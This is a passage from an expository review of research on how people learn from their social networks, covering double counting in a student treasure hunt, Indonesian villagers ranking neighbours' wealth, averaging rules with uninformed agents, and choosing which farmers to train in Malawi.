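An earlier project had recorded the same students' close friendships, but these were a poor guide to who learned from whom. Only 28% of the conversations were between close friends, and another 19% were between friends of friends. Students gave a close friend's suggestion less than 10% of the weight they gave their own. Researchers who map friendships or family ties and assume that information follows them may miss many of the conversations people learn from.

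### Whether the students double counted

The researchers compared two models of how students combined what they heard. In one, people tag each piece of information with its original source. In the other, they pass on only a net total. In the two-bag example, suppose that P and Q have drawn blue balls, and R and S yellow ones. Q and S both hear from R, then both talk to P. With tags, P knows of four different balls, two of each colour, and is left at even odds. Without tags, Q reports a total of 0 and S reports 2 for yellow. P subtracts one for P's own blue ball and ends up with a total of 1 for yellow, because R's ball has been counted twice.

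If students double count, they should give more weight to a suggestion that can reach them by more routes. The data at first seemed contradictory, because the weight they gave to a direct partner's suggestion did not rise consistently with the number of extra routes through mutual contacts, but the weight they gave to a suggestion from a partner's partner did.

The difference can be explained by students not always passing suggestions on. They always learn a direct partner's suggestion, so extra routes add nothing unless students count the same suggestion more than once. They hear a second-hand suggestion only if someone repeats it, which is more likely with more routes. Mobius and colleagues estimated that an intermediary passed on a suggestion about 20% of the time. The table applies their formulas to both models, using that rate and a weight of 0.41 for other people's suggestions. The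 predictions in the last column assume exactly three extra routes, so they are minimums.

| Weight relative to one's own suggestion | No extra routes | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct partner, observed | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Direct partner, with tags | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Direct partner, with double counting | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Partner's partner, observed | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
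| Partner's partner, with tags | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Partner's partner, with double counting | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The figures for partners' partners barely distinguish the models. For direct partners, the weights rise roughly as double counting predicts until there are three or more routes, when they fall back to the level that tags predict. The evidence against double counting in these averages therefore depends heavily on one group of well-connected pairs.

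Mobius and colleagues also fitted a mixture of the two models, on a scale from 0 (perfect tagging) to 1 (full double counting). Matching the averages gave estimates close to 0, but with standard errors of about 0.2 to 0.3, so a fair amount of double counting remains possible. Matching every student's individual answers gave 0.04, with a standard error of 0.06. Both methods make full double counting very unlikely.

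One exception is that students gave about 60% more weight to partners they reported talking to more than once, which looks like counting the same suggestion twice. The effect was only marginally significant, and these conversations were about 6% of the total. Students may also have been more likely to list a partner repeatedly if they remembered that partner's suggestion well.

The researchers observed suggestions, final answers and the names of conversation partners, but they inferred the tags. Nobody recorded whether a student said "Napoleon" or "Sarah's suggestion was Napoleon". A student who ignored second-hand news about anyone they had already spoken to would produce the same pattern without keeping track of every source.

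The treasure hunt, like the two-bag experiment in Karnataka and Mexico City, can't separate averaging from multiplicative pooling, because students didn't report how sure they were. Mobius and colleagues describe the model without tags as a version of DeGroot's, but people in that model add up signals, which amounts to multiplying beliefs.

### Who is poor in an Indonesian hamlet

Unlike the answers in the treasure hunt, information about a neighbour's income goes out of date. In *Network Structure and the Aggregation of Information* (2016), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues studied how well Indonesian villagers knew which households were better off. In late 2008, a survey firm visited hamlets averaging 53 households each, and the analysis covers 631 of these hamlets. In each one, interviewers asked eight randomly chosen households and the hamlet head to rank the others from richest to poorest.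 The researchers compared the rankings with each household's measured spending per person and with where it placed itself on a six-step ladder from poor to rich. They mapped the networks from family ties and shared membership of local groups.

Villagers said they didn't know in 19% of comparisons. When they answered, they were wrong 36% of the time judged by spending and 27% judged by the ladder, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Some of the apparent errors must come from mismeasured spending.

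Better-connected households ranked others more accurately. Households with five more links had error rates about 5 percentage points lower across the whole sample, but only 1.4 points lower when compared with others in the same hamlet. People also made fewer mistakes about households close to them in the network. Alatas and colleagues describe these results as correlations, since sociable people may know more for other reasons. They may also see for themselves how their neighbours live.

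The researchers then fitted a model of gossip. In each period, every household's wealth changes a little and its neighbours get a rough idea of how wealthy it is. People pass on only the most recent news they have, and each retelling adds an error. They use Bayes's rule to combine everything they hear, treating each report as independent and giving less weight to news that has travelled further. Once their information is too uncertain, they stop repeating it and tell an interviewer that they don't know. People in this model need to know only how far each neighbour is from the household in question. The researchers estimate that full Bayesians would have to allow for more than 80 trillion routes between two people in a typical hamlet.

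The estimates imply that each retelling adds an error whose variance is about 10% of the variance of wealth, and that news stops after roughly four steps. The researchers estimated only these two quantities from the villagers' rankings. They assumed, citing laboratory evidence, that people treat reports as independent, so the model's fit isn't further evidence that people double count.

The researchers had fitted the model only to differences within hamlets, so comparing hamlets with each other was a stricter test. If one hamlet had more links than another at every level, from its least to its most connected households, the model predicted that it would be 25 percentage points less likely to have the higher error rate than if it had fewer links at every level. The actual difference was 14 points when errors were measured by spending and 17 when they were measured by the ladder.

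The model did worse on clustering, which measures how often two contacts of the same person are also linked to each other. With other features of the network held constant, the model predicted more mistakes in more clustered hamlets, but the villagers there made fewer. More mistakes would be expected if people treated reports as independent, because one piece of news can reach them by several overlapping routes and be counted more than once. The villagers may have done better because people share more than the latest news, or because those in close-knit hamlets see more for themselves. The result gives no sign that double counting was their main problem.

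In the same hamlets, the researchers tested ways to choose recipients for a cash payment of about $3, randomly assigning each hamlet to use a statistical formula, a village meeting, or both. Meetings did better relative to the formula in hamlets whose networks should spread information well, but only when the results were judged by where people placed themselves on the ladder. The network made no clear difference when the results were judged by spending. Villagers may share an idea of poverty that spending doesn't capture. If so, the network spreads a standard for judging wealth as well as facts about it.

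### People with no opinion yet

The 19% of "don't know" answers are a problem for the averaging rule, which assumes that everybody starts with an opinion. Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2021), in *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents*, change the rule so that people ignore anyone without an opinion:

new opinion = average of the last opinions of those, among oneself and one's neighbours, who have one

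People with no informed neighbours stay uninformed, and someone with only one informed neighbour adopts that neighbour's opinion. Once everyone has an opinion, the rule becomes ordinary averaging.

Multiplying beliefs with full weights would not need this change, because a neighbour who knows nothing about the two bags gives each a probability of 50%, which adds zero to the listener's log-odds. Averaging in the same report would move the listener's belief back towards 50%.

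Suppose seven people stand in a line and want to know the depth of a well. The first three have measured it, at 10, 10 and 16 metres, and the other four have no idea. The third person's 16 passes down the line, one person per round, before the first three have finished averaging among themselves. The group settles on 14.1 metres, although the average of the measurements is 12. The third person has 69% of the influence on the group's estimate because they stand next to the people who knew nothing.

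If the second, fourth and sixth people in the line had made the measurements instead, each would have had about a third of the influence. The group's estimate would then have been within about 0.1 metres of 12, whichever of the three had measured 16. When the informed people stand together, their three measurements are worth only as much as 1.9 independent ones.

When the people who start with opinions are clustered together, information is lost because those in the middle of a cluster have no uninformed neighbors to tell. Banerjee and colleagues give an example in which 300 people form a circle and eight of them, in two small clusters, start with an opinion of 0 or 1. The eight opinions average 0.375, but the group settles at about 0.75 because the people at the edges of the clusters have almost all the influence.

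Golub and Jackson's condition for a wise crowd, that nobody keeps too much influence, does not protect against this. Banerjee and colleagues describe a network in which nobody has more than three neighbours, yet one person's first opinion can take over almost completely. Nearly everyone is on a large ring, and a branching tree in the middle connects distant parts of it. The opinion that starts closest to one of the tree's branches spreads through the tree to the rest of the ring before the others have travelled far. Banerjee and colleagues also proved that on more realistic networks, with mostly local links and a few distant ones, randomly placed opinions keep a reasonable share of their combined value.

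"Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents" also simulates the rule on advice networks from 75 villages in Karnataka, with 2 to 30 randomly chosen households starting with an opinion. On average, 22.4% of the information was lost, meaning that ten opinions were worth about eight independent ones. When 20 informed households came from only three parts of the village, the loss was 34.4%. Villages lost more information when some starting opinions were the first to reach many more households than others. Inequality in the number of links each household had did not predict the loss.

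Like the earlier simulation of the majority rule on Karnataka networks, this one shows what would happen if villagers followed a given rule, but not whether they do.

### Which farmers to train in Malawi

Agricultural programmes often train a few farmers and rely on them to spread a new technique. In *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021) ran a randomized trial in 200 villages to test whether it matters which farmers are trained. The villages were in three districts of Malawi, and the country's agriculture ministry was a partner, according to *Making Networks Work for Policy*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specializes in trials of anti-poverty programmes.

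In some villages, the researchers mapped the social network and used theories of how information spreads to choose the farmers. In others, they relied on a government extension worker, who advises farmers, or used the distance between houses as a cheap substitute for network data. They found that targeting central farmers was important for getting the technique to spread. Because they randomized the method of choosing farmers, this is stronger evidence than a correlation between connections and adoption would be.

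They favour a threshold explanation, in which many farmers must learn from more than one person before they adopt. Suppose five farmers live along a road, each talks only to the farmers next door, and a programme trains two of them in a technique. If one informed neighbour is enough, the technique eventually reaches all five, whichever two the programme trains. If farmers need two informed neighbours, training the two at the ends persuades nobody else, because no farmer lives next to both. Training the second and fourth persuades the farmer in the middle, but the technique spreads no further because the farmers at the ends have only one neighbour each.

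This is nearly the opposite of the lesson from averaging with uninformed people. If people average, a programme should spread out its informed people so that each has a similar territory, but if people need two informed contacts, some trained farmers must share a neighbour. A programme that follows the wrong theory could waste much of its training.

The need for two contacts is an inference. In the published abstract, Beaman and colleagues describe the results as "consistent with a model" in which many farmers need several sources. They were more definite in the working paper's abstract, where they wrote that the results indicated such learning among "most farmers". The later wording is easier to defend, because central farmers might also succeed by talking to more people or by being more respected. The averaging rule also gives well-connected people more influence.

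Adoption can rise with the number of informed contacts even if farmers have no threshold, and extra routes were hard to interpret in the treasure hunt for the same reason. If each informed contact independently has a 20% chance of mentioning the technique, a farmer with one contact hears of it 20% of the time and a farmer with two hears of it 36% of the time, so adoption rises even if hearing once is enough to persuade anyone. The two explanations differ in their predictions for farmers with exactly one informed contact, who should never adopt under a strict threshold of two or more but sometimes do under diffusion.

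Even if farmers really do need two contacts before they adopt, several rules could explain it. Suppose that farmers start undecided and adopt only if they are at least 80% sure that the technique works. If each contact's report is as strong as the evidence from one yellow ball, a Bayesian or a farmer who multiplies beliefs reaches 71% after one report and 86% after two. A farmer who averages beliefs, and whose contacts are certain, reaches 75% after one report and 83% after two. All of them adopt after the second report, as does a farmer who simply waits for two contacts.

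The rules would lead to different choices if both contacts had learned from the same trained farmer and had no experience of their own, because only a Bayesian who knew this would ignore the second contact. But a map of social ties doesn't show who learned from whom.

### Where the field and the laboratory disagree

Both kinds of study suggest that people give too little weight to what others know. In the treasure hunt, students gave someone else's suggestion an estimated 0.41 to 0.56 of the weight they gave their own, depending on the estimation method. The figure from the conversations in Chennai, 0.46, falls within that range. The match is partly luck, because the discount varied with the setting, and the students in the treasure hunt may also have doubted or misremembered what they were told.

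Most of the villagers in the Karnataka laboratory experiment double counted, acting as if each repeated guess were new evidence, but the students in the treasure hunt apparently did not. Mobius and colleagues point to two differences in design. Laboratory players could pass on only guesses, so they could not say where their evidence came from. They also heard from every neighbour in every round, whereas the students heard a few scattered remarks, often from people they knew, and could more easily remember the sources.

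The Bonn experiment fits this explanation. Hints led most students there to correct for a shared source, and a tag in conversation may work the same way.

But the participants differed too, not just the conditions. In the laboratory, Mexican undergraduates came much closer to Bayesian reasoning than villagers did, and the treasure hunt's participants were also university students. The Indonesian and Malawian studies looked at villagers but did not test for double counting. Without a treasure hunt in a village, it is hard to say how much of the conflict between the results comes from real conversation and how much from differences between the participants.

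If Mobius and colleagues are right about the cause, double counting should be worst on the subjects people discuss most, because news about them travels far and people lose track of where it came from. They suggest experiments that vary how much people talk, but leave open whether many real subjects are discussed enough for the bias to matter.
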